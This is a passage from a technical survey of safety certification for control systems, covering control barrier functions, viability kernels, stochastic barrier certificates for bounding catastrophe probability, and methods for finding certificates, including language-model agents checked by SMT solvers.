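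Replacing 0.1 with a larger coefficient p shortens the distance but requires harder braking. On the edge of the set, where v = p(d − 2), the filter requires braking of at least pv. At 20 m/s, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² can therefore use a p of at most 0.25, which still means a distance of 82 metres. The linear rule uses full braking only at the highest speed and brakes more gently as the car slows, whereas the kernel is based on full braking all the way to a stop.

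Xiao and Belta simulated a car that starts 100 metres behind a slower one and must stay at least 10 metres away. They compared square-root, linear and quadratic functions in the chain. The square-root version restricted the car from the start and, at one setting, kept it from reaching its desired speed. The quadratic version restricted the car later, but then tended to require stronger braking. They scaled the functions down until the braking stayed within the car's limits. After 20 seconds, the car was almost exactly at the 10-metre limit under the square-root and linear versions, and about 13 metres farther back under the quadratic one.

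Ames and colleagues apply the version with constant multiples, which they call an exponential control barrier function, to a robot walking on stepping stones. The foot has to land on a stone at the end of each step, but a barrier condition has to hold at every moment. They therefore keep the foot inside one circle and outside another throughout the step, and choose the circles so that the region between them meets the ground on the stone.

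The construction can fail if the action loses its effect at some states. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (2024) illustrates this with an object on a line whose acceleration is the action u. For a limit such as 1 − x² ≥ 0, the second derivative is −2(dx/dt)² − 2xu, so the action does not affect it at x = 0. With α₁ and α₂ both equal to the identity, the filter's inequality at x = 0 becomes 1 − 2(dx/dt)² ≥ 0. An object crossing the centre faster than about 0.71 units per second violates this inequality whatever the action, even though strong enough brakes could still keep it within the limit.

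### Action limits and conflicting constraints

A function that satisfies the definition when actions are unlimited may fail it when they are limited. Xu and colleagues observe that, without limits, any h for which b is never zero is a control barrier function. Real brakes have limited force, so the program may have no solution at some states, and the engineer must decide beforehand what the machine should do in those states.

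One way to avoid this is to build h from an emergency manoeuvre that the machine can certainly perform. Ames and colleagues define h as the lowest value B would take during the manoeuvre. They prove that, under some smoothness conditions, h is a control barrier function, {h ≥ 0} lies in S, and the manoeuvre always satisfies the inequality. The program therefore always has a solution. For an approaching car whose manoeuvre is to brake at 2.5 m/s² until it stops, h = d − 2 − v²/5.

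Several constraints can conflict even if each is feasible alone. Suppose avoiding the wall requires u ≤ −2.5, but the car must brake no harder than 1 m/s² because a lorry is close behind, so u ≥ −1. No action satisfies both. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure the conflict by finding the action whose worst slack is largest. Here that action is −1.75, which misses each requirement by 0.75, so the margin is −0.75. A margin of zero or more means the program has a solution.

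In Yang and He's simplest case, a drone flies away from two radio stations at about 20 m/s and must stay within range of both. The easiest way to satisfy one station's constraint is to brake and veer towards that station, but veering takes the drone away from the other. At one time step the margin was 12 m/s². After the ordinary filter's action, the predicted margin half a second later was −0.19, although each constraint could still be satisfied separately. Yang and He predict the next margin for nine actions, ranging from the ordinary filter's choice to the one that maximises the present margin. The action they chose left a margin of 1.46.

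They then simulated four drones from 20 starting conditions. In an easy task, their controller never changed the ordinary filter's commands. In a harder one, the ordinary filter's program became infeasible in all 20 runs, after 32 or 32.5 seconds. Their controller began to intervene 1 to 2 seconds earlier and completed every run. But it predicts only one step ahead, so a positive predicted margin does not rule out a later conflict.

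A lasting guarantee has to treat the constraints together. The kernel for "avoid the wall and the lorry" can be smaller than the overlap of the two separate kernels, because the policy that avoids the wall may cause a collision with the lorry. *Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking* (Yoon, Hussain and Annaswamy, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions, for a class of linear systems, for a barrier-based program to have a solution at every state of a chosen set. If no choice of the barrier's parameters meets these conditions, the paper's procedure proposes a looser limit on the actions. The looser limit helps only if the original was conservative or the machine can be given stronger actuators.

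### Disturbances

A filter computes dh/dt from a model, but the real rate may be lower. Suppose disturbances reduce it by at most δ, so that dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ. The right-hand side is zero at h = −δ/α, so a system that starts with h ≥ 0 stays in the set {h ≥ −δ/α}. This set is slightly larger than {h ≥ 0} and shrinks toward it as δ decreases. Kolathaya and Ames call this property input-to-state safety.

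In their earlier example, a disturbance drove x past its limit of 2 and on without bound. With the action included, that system is dx/dt = −x + x²u. They keep x near the limit by choosing u = −x², which pushes back harder as x grows. With h = 2 − x and a disturbance w added to the action,

dh/dt = x + x⁴ − x²w = x + (x² − w/2)² − w²/4 ≥ −h − w²/4.

Because x = 2 − h, the state stays below 2 + w²/4, or 2.25 when w = 1. This bound is conservative, since h is rising at x = 2 for any disturbance below 4.5.

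Such results require a controller that can push the system back toward the set from outside. The car with h = W cannot do this, because at h = −1 and 20 m/s, with α = 0.5, the filter would need braking of 5.125 m/s², which is more than the brakes can supply. The function based on gentler braking, d − 2 − v²/5, needs only about 2.56 m/s² at the same h and speed. It gives up some of the kernel but leaves braking capacity in reserve for recovery.

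If we know how large the disturbance can be, we can require the inequality to hold in the worst case. Suppose a slope or worn tyres can reduce the car's braking by up to 0.5 m/s². We can then rely on only 4.5 m/s², so the function becomes d − 2 − v²/9. At d = 62 and 20 m/s, the filter requires braking of 3.25 m/s² instead of 2.5, and the edge of the set moves from 42 metres to 46.4.

Treating an unknown but constant quantity, such as a vehicle's mass, as a disturbance can make a controller overly cautious. Taylor and Ames instead update an estimate of the quantity while the system runs. Their controller must keep the system safe even while the estimate is improving, whereas one that only stabilises the system can let the state drift during that time. Their method therefore needs stronger assumptions about how wrong the first estimate may be.

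### Sampling and delay

A digital filter calculates an action and applies it until the next reading, so the inequality may stop holding in between. Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, shrinks the safe set to allow for this. In his example, two vehicles must stay at least 3 metres apart, the gap can close at up to 8.5 m/s, and the controller checks it every 0.3 seconds. The gap can shrink by 2.55 metres between checks, so it must be at least 5.55 metres at one check to guarantee at least 3 metres until the next. A message delay of 0.1 seconds adds 0.85 metres to the required gap.

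This protects the vehicles only until the controller acts. Malik assumes that each intervention immediately returns the system to the shrunken set, but brakes cannot restore a gap at once. For a vehicle with momentum, shrinking {h ≥ 0} makes more sense because that set already allows for stopping. A car at 20 m/s on the edge of the kernel is 42 metres from the wall. If it coasts for 0.1 seconds before its brakes respond, it travels 2 metres in that time and stops exactly at the wall. If the driver is accelerating fully during the delay, h can fall at up to 41 m/s, so the filter should begin full braking while h is still at least 4.1 metres.

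### Why the set lies inside the kernel

A valid control barrier function can never certify a state that is already lost. Suppose {h ≥ 0} lies in S, and a controller satisfies the main theorem and produces trajectories that exist for all time. The controller then holds {h ≥ 0}, and any set inside S that some policy can hold lies inside the kernel. Hence

{h ≥ 0} ⊆ Viab(S) ⊆ S.

A negative h may mean that the state is outside the kernel, or only that the engineer chose a cautious function. For example, a car at 100 metres and 20 m/s is in the kernel, but if the high-order barrier uses a coefficient of 0.1, its second function, ψ₁, is negative there.

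The proof needs a controller, which the inequality alone does not always provide. Hirsch and colleagues construct a system in which h satisfies the inequality on a disc, but the state must leave the disc from its rightmost point. The state can move only up or down at unit speed and cannot stand still, and both directions lead outside. They also show that even without a continuous controller, the inequality guarantees that some choice of actions keeps the system in {h > 0}. Extending this guarantee to states with h = 0 requires further assumptions, such as dynamics that are linear in the action and a set of actions without gaps.

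### W as a barrier

The largest possible set comes from W, since {W ≥ 0} is the whole kernel. Choi and colleagues show that W is a control barrier function if it is differentiable there. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation implies that the best action never makes W fall, so

max over u of ∇W · f(x, u) ≥ 0 ≥ −α(W)

wherever W ≥ 0, for every choice of α.

Taking the action that solves the reachability problem is usually a poor way to drive. For the approaching car, keeping W from falling means braking fully, even 10 kilometres from the wall. Engineers who use W therefore often leave the controller alone until W is close to zero, then switch to the safest action. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls this a least-restrictive filter. It rarely interferes, but according to Choi and colleagues the sudden switching can make the motion jerky. Using W in a barrier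 inequality instead lets it fall at a rate of up to αW, so the braking builds up gradually.

Choi and colleagues build this allowance into the value itself. Their control barrier-value function is

max over policies of the minimum over t of e^(γt) B(x(t)),

taken over a chosen time horizon, and in the full version against the worst disturbance. The growing factor e^(γt) offsets a margin that shrinks at a rate of up to γ. It is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of the result, and the states with a value of zero or more are still those that can remain in S over the horizon. With γ = 0 the function is the ordinary reachability value. For a car at 62 metres and 10 m/s, W is 50, because the car must come 10 metres closer before it stops. With γ = 0.5 the new value is 60, the present margin, because the loss of 10 metres is slow enough to be allowed.

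Like W, these functions can have corners. Hirsch and colleagues replace the gradient at a corner with the gradient of any smooth function that touches h there from above, and require the inequality to hold for every such function. They prove that the continuous functions satisfying this condition are exactly those that guarantee a limited rate of approach to the boundary. These functions are also exactly the control barrier-value functions that do not change with the time horizon. The wider definition is useful even for simple shapes such as an open square, whose corners prevent any differentiable barrier from certifying that a system stays inside.

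The maximum of two such barriers is also a barrier, because the controller can follow whichever is larger. The minimum may not be, because the controller would have to satisfy both barriers at once, which may be impossible, as with the wall and the lorry.

Reachability can also improve an existing barrier. The usual computation starts from B and lowers the values round by round. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) starts from a candidate h instead and proves that the resulting values never exceed those of the usual computation at the same round.

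For example, in the simplified car model with whole-number distances and speeds, we can start with a very conservative set that contains only the seven states in which the car is parked. The first round adds the states with speed 1 from which the car can stop before the limit. The second and third rounds add the corresponding states with speeds 2 and 3, which gives all 18 states of the kernel. Every intermediate set is safe, because the car can reach a parked state from any state in it without leaving S.

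That safety depends on the starting set. If the candidate is not a valid barrier, an early result guarantees only that the car can stay in S for as many steps as the computation has run rounds. A good candidate may reduce the number of rounds, but the computation still needs a value for every grid point.

### The four functions compared

In the table, X₀ is the set of starting states and β is a barrier certificate with positive values on the safe side.

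| Function | What it asserts | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = V − θ | B ≥ 0: the state is acceptable now | A measure V and a threshold θ | One evaluation of V, with no information about the future |
| Barrier certificate β | Under one fixed policy, no trajectory from X₀ reaches C | The dynamics, the policy, X₀ and C | A search that can fail even when the system is safe, and a new check if the policy changes |
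| Kernel, with W | W ≥ 0: some policy keeps the system in S for ever. W < 0: none does | The dynamics, the action limits and any bounds on disturbances | On a grid, computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Control barrier function h | h ≥ 0: a suitable controller can keep the system in {h ≥ 0}. h < 0: no conclusion | The dynamics, the action limits and a function that passes the test throughout its set | A small program at every step, the work of finding h, and often the loss of some viable states |

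## Barriers under noise: bounding the probability of catastrophe

A safety filter can account for a disturbance of known maximum size, but many disturbances have no clear maximum. Engineers often model gusts or fluctuating demand with a normal distribution, under which arbitrarily large disturbances have positive probability. No policy can then guarantee safety against every disturbance, so the realistic aim is an upper bound on the probability of entering C.

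### How small risks add up

Suppose the probability of entering C at each step is at least p > 0, whatever has happened so far. The chance of avoiding C for T steps is then at most (1 − p)ᵀ, which tends to zero as T grows. With p = 0.0001, the chance of catastrophe within 10,000 steps is at least 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Catastrophe is certain in the long run, so the set of states from which the system stays safe for ever with probability one is empty.

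When S is bounded and the actions are limited, normal noise added to the state can push the system out of S from anywhere inside it. In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) distinguish two cases over an infinite horizon. If S contains a region that the system never leaves once inside, the probability of safety is the chance of reaching that region without entering C first. Otherwise, it is zero.

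Bounded noise can lead to the same result. Suppose x changes to 0.5x + w at each step, where w is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If S is the interval from −3 to 3, the system is safe forever once it is between −2 and 2, because no value of w can take it out of that interval. If S runs only from −1.5 to 1.5, a system at 0 is sure to be safe after the next step, but three values of w above 0.99 in a row take it out of S from any starting point in S. Such a run is certain to happen eventually, although it is very unlikely at any given time. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove the general rule in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. If S is closed and bounded and the dynamics are continuous, some state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if S contains a nonempty set that no possible disturbance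 can take the system out of.

They use this rule to certify systems whose noise distribution is unknown. They first compute such a set, then use noise samples to bound the probability of reaching it safely within K steps. If each step goes as required with probability at least 1 − ε, the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. For ε = 0.001 and K = 20, this bound is about 98%.

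The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states a similar rule in terms of absorbing sets, which are sets that a system, once inside, stays in with probability one. It lists computing these sets as an open problem. The infinite-horizon safety probability is also very sensitive to errors in the model. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a bound on a model's one-step error does not generally extend to an infinite horizon. For example, a system that never leaves a safe region in the model has a computed safety probability of one. If the real system has a one-in-a-million chance of entering C at each step, the true probability is zero.

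### A bound from one function

A stochastic barrier is a function M with these properties:

- M(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- M(x) ≥ 1 at every state in C;
- from every state in S, the expected value of M after one step is at most M(x) + c, for some constant c ≥ 0.

High values of M mean danger, the opposite of B. To derive the bound, imagine that the system stops for good when it enters C. The expected value of M then rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most M(x₀) + cT. On every path that has entered C, the final value of M is at least 1, and on every other path it is at least 0. The expected final value is therefore at least the probability of having entered C, which gives

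P(the system enters C within T steps) ≤ M(x₀) + cT.

With M(x₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.00001, the bound on the probability of catastrophe is 2% at 1,000 steps and 101% at 100,000 steps. The second bound is vacuous, though the actual probability may still be low.

If c = 0, the bound is M(x₀) for every T, so it holds for all time. M is then a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value is never above its present value, and the all-time bound is Ville's inequality. If a system is certain to enter C eventually, no such M can give a bound below 100%.

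As an example, suppose an island has ten barrels of fuel. Each day its store grows by one barrel with probability 0.6 and shrinks by one with probability 0.4, and catastrophe is an empty store. Let M = (2/3)ʳ, where r is the number of barrels. M is 1 when the store is empty, and its expected value a day later is

0.6 × (2/3)M + 0.4 × (3/2)M = M.

So c = 0, and the chance that the island ever runs out is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. The store tends to grow, and each extra barrel reduces the future risk by a third, so the risk does not build up to certainty.

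Suppose the tank holds only 20 barrels, so the island loses any surplus when the tank is full. From a full tank, the expected value of M a day later is 1.2M, a rise of about 0.00006. The island is now certain to run out eventually, and the bound on the probability that it does so within T days becomes 0.017 + 0.00006T, which exceeds 100% after about 16,000 days. The fuel actually lasts about 49,000 days on average. The bound is pessimistic because it adds the largest expected rise every day, although M rises on average only when the tank is full, which is about a third of the time.

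Some quantities are uncertain but have no credible probability distribution. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) considers a water tank with random rainfall and a monthly demand that can lie anywhere in a known range. It treats demand as an adversary's choice. The bound on the chance that the tank runs dry assumes the highest demand, and the bound on the chance that it overflows assumes the lowest. In more complicated systems the worst choice can vary from state to state, so the condition on M uses the highest value that any permitted choice could produce, averaged over the random input.

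### Allowing M to rise for a few steps

It can be hard to find an M that never rises on average. A k-inductive certificate requires this only over k steps at a time. M may rise by up to c on average in a single step, but its expected value after k steps must be no higher than at the start. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, give the resulting bound. If M is at most λ₀ at every starting state, the probability of ever entering C is at most

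kλ₀ + k(k − 1)c/2.

For k = 3, the proof splits the time steps into three sequences: 0, 3, 6, …; 1, 4, 7, …; and 2, 5, 8, …. M is a supermartingale along each sequence, and its expected starting values are at most λ₀, λ₀ + c and λ₀ + 2c. Adding these three values gives the bound. With λ₀ = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the bound is 3.3% for all time, whereas the one-step bound exceeds 3.3% after 23 steps. The disadvantage is that the k-step bound includes λ₀ k times.

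Oumer and colleagues also use several functions in succession. The expected value of each function after a step is at most a fixed multiple of the previous function's current value, and only the last function has to be a supermartingale. They test this on a system that changes x to 0.5x plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.05, starts between 2 and 2.3, and must avoid the band from 1.6 to 1.9. A single cubic polynomial guarantees a safety probability of only at least 0.6%, while a polynomial of degree ten raises this bound to 38.9%. Three cubics in succession give a bound of 27%, and four cubics combined with k-induction give 49.5%.

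All these figures are far too low. The first step takes the system to between about 1.0 and 1.15, well past the band, and only a disturbance of at least nine standard deviations could land it there instead. The polynomials do badly because they have to be low at 2 and at least 1 at 1.9. The guarantee also covers the system only while x stays between 0 and 3, since the analysis stops the process when it leaves that range.

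The method does better on a predator-prey model. Oumer and colleagues found no single polynomial certificate up to degree eight, but two polynomials of degree five guaranteed safety with probability 85.6%, after about 14 seconds of computation.

### Probabilistic kernels

The viability kernel also has a version for noise, with a tolerated risk δ and a horizon of T steps:

Viab(S; δ, T) = {x : some policy keeps the system in S for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ}.

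This is a probabilistic kernel, and also a finite-horizon kernel when T is finite. Without noise and with δ = 0, it is the set that remains after T rounds of the elimination described earlier. The kernel grows as δ rises and shrinks as T rises. An island with 11 barrels cannot run out within ten days, so it is in the ten-day kernel even for δ = 0. With the 20-barrel tank, the kernel for T = ∞ is empty for every δ below 1.

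To compute the kernel, let Rₖ(x) be the lowest achievable probability of entering C within k steps. R₀ is 1 on C and 0 on S. In each later round Rₖ₊₁ is again 1 on C, and on S it is

Rₖ₊₁(x) = min over u of the expected value of Rₖ at the next state.

The kernel contains the states where R_T ≤ δ. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) credits this safety problem to a 2008 paper by Abate and colleagues. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that, under some continuity conditions, the best policy needs only the current state and the number of steps left, and never has to randomize.

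A policy can always keep the state inside an ordinary kernel, but not always inside a probabilistic one. A state with a 1% risk may lead by chance to a state with a 30% risk, as long as the average over the possible next states is 1%. Risk also accumulates when the horizon is renewed. If the operators of a dam confirm every January that the risk for the coming year is at most 1%, the risk over a century can reach 63%.

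### How loose the bounds are

Computing R exactly is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, derive barrier bounds from this calculation. Under a fixed policy, M is at least R₀ everywhere. If Rₖ ≤ M + ck, then for a state in S

Rₖ₊₁(x) ≤ (expected next value of M) + ck ≤ M(x) + c(k + 1),

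and in C the inequality holds because M is already at least 1. The barrier bound is therefore never below the exact risk, but it may be well above it.

Chen and colleagues use a more general condition, in which the expected next value of M is at most M/α + β. Setting α = 1 and β = c gives the condition above. Earlier methods restricted α and β more than necessary. Chen and colleagues instead check that the final bound is at least 1 at every state in C.

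In the first example, each step multiplies x by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5. x starts at −0.9 and must stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps. The exact probability of failure is 23.2%, while the best upper bound is 58.9% with the new conditions and 59.0% with the old ones. The new conditions help more when α is badly chosen. At α = 1.01, they give a bound of 59.2%, compared with 74.3% for the older method that still works there.

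Chen and colleagues' second example is a random walk that adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 at each step. It starts within 0.1 of zero and must stay between −1 and 1 for 20 steps. A simple barrier is M = x². Its expected value rises by the variance of the noise at each step, so c = 0.01 and the bound is 0.01 + 20 × 0.01 = 21%. The best bound they found is 19%, under both the old and the new conditions. They suggest that the new conditions gave no improvement because the existing bounds were already quite tight, but a standard calculation for random walks puts the true probability of leaving this range below 6%.

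Laurenti and Lahijanian study the same walk over 10 steps, starting within 0.25 of zero. The table gives their guaranteed probabilities of safety.

| Method | Probability of safety |
|---|---|
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 2 | at least 0.1% |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | at least 82.75% |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 12 or 16 | at least 83.86% |
| Barrier, neural network | at least 80.2% |
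| Grid with cells 0.1 wide | at least 75.1% |
| Grid with cells 0.02 wide | at least 97.5% |
| True value | 98.84% |

The figure for degree 2 must come from a poor search, because x² has degree 2 and guarantees 83.75%. Raising the degree from 12 to 16 did not improve the guarantee. An M that matches C more closely does not necessarily help either. If M is 1 on C and 0 on S, then c is the highest one-step risk anywhere in S, which is about 50% at the edge, so the bound guarantees nothing after two steps. A grid avoids this problem by calculating the risk separately for each cell. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that its result converges to the true probability as the cells shrink, but grids are still practical only for systems with few state variables.

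### Noise in continuous time

In continuous time, the usual model is

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u)dt + σ(x)dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk whose steps become ever smaller and more frequent. Over a short time dt, Brownian motion typically moves by about √dt. The square of this movement is about dt, so the curvature of h affects its average rate of change as much as the velocity does. The expected rate of h is

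∇h · (f + gu) + ½ tr(σᵀ ∇²h σ),

where ∇²h is the matrix of second derivatives and tr adds the entries on a matrix's diagonal. In one dimension the second term is ½σ²h″. For a point that only jitters, with σ = 1, the function h = 1 − x² falls at an average rate of 1, although the noise pushes left and right equally.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) put this expected rate into the usual barrier inequality, requiring it to be at least −h, and concluded that the system stays safe with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted this with plain Brownian motion and h = x. The expected rate of h is then zero, which satisfies the inequality wherever h ≥ 0. But a path that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of crossing zero within one unit of time, and this chance approaches 100% as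 the time allowed grows. The average of h stays at 1 because paths that move upwards offset those that cross.

So and colleagues also give a condition that does ensure safety with probability one. Let m be the expected rate of h and s the strength of the noise in h. Then for some strictly increasing function α with α(0) = 0,

m ≥ s²/h − h²α(h).

To keep the system from reaching the boundary, the inward push has to grow roughly like s²/h close to it. If s is constant and the push grows only like 1/√h, the system still has a positive chance of reaching the boundary, even though the push becomes infinite there. No real motor or brake can supply an unlimited push, so when noise persists at the boundary, engineers generally have to settle for a probabilistic guarantee.

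*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) derives a bound for limited control. It requires m ≥ bs²/2 in a band near the boundary, where h is between 0 and μ. In this band, M = e^(−bh) does not rise on average, like (2/3)ʳ for the island's fuel. In the paper's first example, the noise has strength 0.1 and the controller can push with strength 1, so b = 200. Starting from h = 0.0099, the top of the band, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most e^(−1.98), or 13.8%.

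Nishimura and Hoshino state this bound for all time, but their proof covers only one visit to the band. Above μ their condition doesn't limit how M may rise, so the system can return to the band and risk crossing the boundary again. In the example, the controller's response balances a constant push towards the boundary when h = 0.1, and noise keeps carrying the state from there back into the band until it eventually crosses, as happens with the island that has the 20-barrel tank.

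## Finding and checking a barrier

A barrier can protect a system only after someone has found a suitable function and checked that its inequalities hold at every state they cover. No algorithm can do this for every system. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well language models find barrier certificates, cites a 1998 result that safety is undecidable even for systems whose velocity is constant within each of several regions. Practical methods therefore search a limited family of functions.

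### Polynomials and sums of squares

Checking directly that a polynomial is never negative would mean looking at infinitely many states. But a sum of squares, such as (x − y)² + 3y², cannot be negative. Sum-of-squares programming searches for a barrier for which the polynomial in each condition is a sum of squares.

Suppose the starting set X₀ is the set of states where a known polynomial g is at least zero. The program looks for a polynomial σ such that both σ and β − σg are sums of squares. Then β ≥ σg everywhere, and σg ≥ 0 on X₀, so β ≥ 0 on X₀. The program handles the condition on C in the same way. If the condition on the motion must hold at every state, not only where β = 0, all the unknown coefficients enter linearly. The search is then a convex optimisation problem, which solvers handle reliably.

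A system from BarrierBench shows what such a proof looks like. At each step the state (x, y) moves to (−0.01y, 0.01x). It starts with x between 0.1 and 0.4 and y between 0.1 and 0.55, and it must avoid the rectangle where x is between 0.45 and 0.5 and y between 0.6 and 1. With positive values on the safe side, the certificate is

β = 0.5 − x² − y².

β is at least 0.0375 on the starting rectangle and at most −0.0625 on the forbidden one. Each step changes β by 0.9999(x² + y²), a sum of squares, so β never decreases.

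The method needs an exact model, and both the dynamics and the sets must be polynomial or close to it, which rules out neural controllers. The engineer also has to choose the degree of β in advance. To test a polynomial of degree six, the program uses a matrix with one row for every product of variables up to degree three. That is 10 rows for two variables, 286 for ten and 23,426 for fifty. The matrix grows more slowly than a grid would, but its size still limits the method to low degrees when there are many variables. The search can also fail even when a polynomial barrier of the chosen degree exists, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

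### Neural barriers and counterexamples

A neural network can represent barrier shapes that a low-degree polynomial cannot. To train one as a barrier, engineers sample states and use a loss that is zero where the conditions hold and grows with the size of any violation. They then use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas has a solution, to search for a state that violates a condition. If the solver finds one, they add this counterexample to the training data and resume training. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the barrier is valid regardless of how the network was trained. FOSSIL, a tool from 2021, works this way.

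The inputs are again a formula for the dynamics and the sets X₀ and C, but the formula doesn't have to be polynomial. The solver is the weak point because it has to rule out a violation anywhere in the state space. The time this takes grows steeply with the number of variables and neurons, and if the solver runs out of time, the engineer has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Certificates written by language models

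The same loop works when a language model writes the candidate as a formula. Here the language model is a tool for proposing certificates, not the system to be kept safe. BarrierBench contains 100 linear and nonlinear systems with one to eight state variables, in continuous and discrete time. For 68 of them, the language model also has to write the controller.

Taheri and colleagues divide the work among three agents. The first searches a database of solved problems for a similar system, and the second uses that example to propose a certificate. The third tests the proposal on 5,000 sampled states and rejects it if any state violates a condition. Only proposals that pass this test go to an SMT solver. After a failure, the second agent receives the violated conditions and the counterexamples. It first adjusts the coefficients, then adds or removes terms. After four unsuccessful refinements,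 it starts again with a different structure, for up to five rounds.

The sampling stage saves time but proves little, because only 2,000 of the samples come from the state space as a whole. In eight dimensions, even a grid with three points per axis has 6,561 points. The solver provides the guarantee. When a formula contains functions the solver cannot handle, the agent may replace them with Taylor approximations, and the proof then covers the original system only if it also accounts for the approximation error.

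With Claude Sonnet 4, the full framework solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 for a single prompt to the same model. With ChatGPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17 for a single prompt. Claude solved 49 problems on its first attempt with the database, eight more than with the single prompt, so most of the improvement came from repeated attempts and feedback.

Taheri and colleagues compared the framework only against a single prompt, so these figures do not show whether it outperforms sum-of-squares or neural tools. Some of the systems are also easy. The state in the example above shrinks to a hundredth of its size in one step. In one of the controlled systems, the controller can push each of the four state variables directly and without limit, whereas a driver can change a car's distance from a wall only by changing the car's speed, with brakes of limited strength.

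Both language models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current one would probably solve more of the benchmark. Newer work changes other parts of the procedure. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write certificates symbolically, so the search isn't limited to a fixed template with adjustable coefficients. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to synthesize certificates and verifies them with SMT solvers and Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Checking may become the main obstacle as the models improve. The ten problems the framework failed to solve include systems that mix trigonometric and exponential terms, and for some of them the solvers timed out on the candidates.

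### Proving invariance for a given neural controller

A regulator who has to certify a vendor's neural controller cannot retrain it to make the proof easier. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) address this case by looking for a set of states that the system never leaves under the fixed controller. They use α,β-CROWN, a tool that proves bounds on a neural network's outputs. If the tool proves that every state in a box moves to a state in the same box after one control step, then a system that starts in the box stays there at every later step.

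The invariant sets of a nonlinear system are rarely box-shaped, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input. Song and colleagues therefore train a second, invertible network to change the coordinates until a fixed box in the new coordinates appears to be invariant. They train it on states inside the box and on its boundary, the furthest-straying states found by an adversarial search, and difficult boundary states from earlier rounds. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the box is invariant. If it succeeds, mapping the box back to the original coordinates gives a curved invariant set.

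Song and colleagues tried this on 45 controllers: 20 for a pendulum (two state variables), 20 for a pole balanced on a cart (four), and 5 for an aircraft that takes off vertically (six). The method found a proven set for all 45. The baseline found none, but it was designed to adjust the controller during the search, and they had to switch that feature off.

The sets get much smaller relative to their targets as the dimension rises. The median volume was 73% of what domain experts had asked for with the pendulum and 39% with the cart. For the aircraft, the volume was at most 0.025% of the target. In three of the six variables, the aircraft's sets extend further on average than the experts wanted. But a box with the sets' average widths has volume 4.1, and the sets fill only about 0.3% of it, so they must be thin slivers lying at an angle to the axes. An undisturbed aircraft that starts in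 such a set stays there, but a small gust could push it out. An invariant set also keeps a system safe only if the set lies inside S, which has to be checked separately.

### Certificates from sampled trajectories

Engineers without an exact model can work from recorded or simulated runs. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural certificate on trajectories that start at random points of X₀ and last for a fixed time T. Their condition allows β to fall, but more slowly than G/T, where G is the gap between the lowest value of β on X₀ and the highest on C. Within time T, β therefore cannot fall to its values on C.

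The guarantee involves two probabilities. For example, we can have 99% confidence that a new trajectory has at most an ε chance of violating the certificate's conditions. The 99% accounts for the random draw of training trajectories, and ε accounts for the random draw of the new trajectory, which must start from the same distribution. To calculate ε, Rickard and colleagues count how many training trajectories are enough to determine the trained certificate. The others serve much like a test set, so a smaller count gives a smaller ε. The researchers also tighten the condition on β by an amount proportional to the time between readings, to cover what the trajectory does in between. This requires bounds on how sharply the dynamics and the gradient of β can change.

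On a jet-engine model with two variables, 1,000 trajectories gave ε = 0.015 at 99% confidence, after about six minutes of computation. An earlier method needed 257,149 pairs of successive states and 85 minutes, but it reached the stronger conclusion, with the same confidence, that the system is always safe. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. For a system with four variables, it would have needed at least 10¹⁹ samples, while Rickard and colleagues obtained ε = 0.21 from 100 trajectories.

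A risk of 1.5% per run is large for a catastrophe, because over 100 independent runs the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 78%. Someone who only wants to bound the chance of entering C can also get a tighter bound without a certificate. If 1,000 random trajectories all avoid C, elementary statistics gives a bound of 0.46% at the same confidence. The certificate is worth the extra work if the barrier function itself is useful, for example in designing a controller, which Rickard and colleagues are working towards.

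### Penalising failure

Reinforcement learning can keep a system inside the viability kernel without computing the kernel first. The designer subtracts a penalty p from the reward whenever the system fails, and the program learns the policy with the highest total reward. *Safe Value Functions* proves that, under its assumptions, there is a finite p* such that, for every p > p*, every optimal policy keeps the system in the kernel if it starts there, and earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

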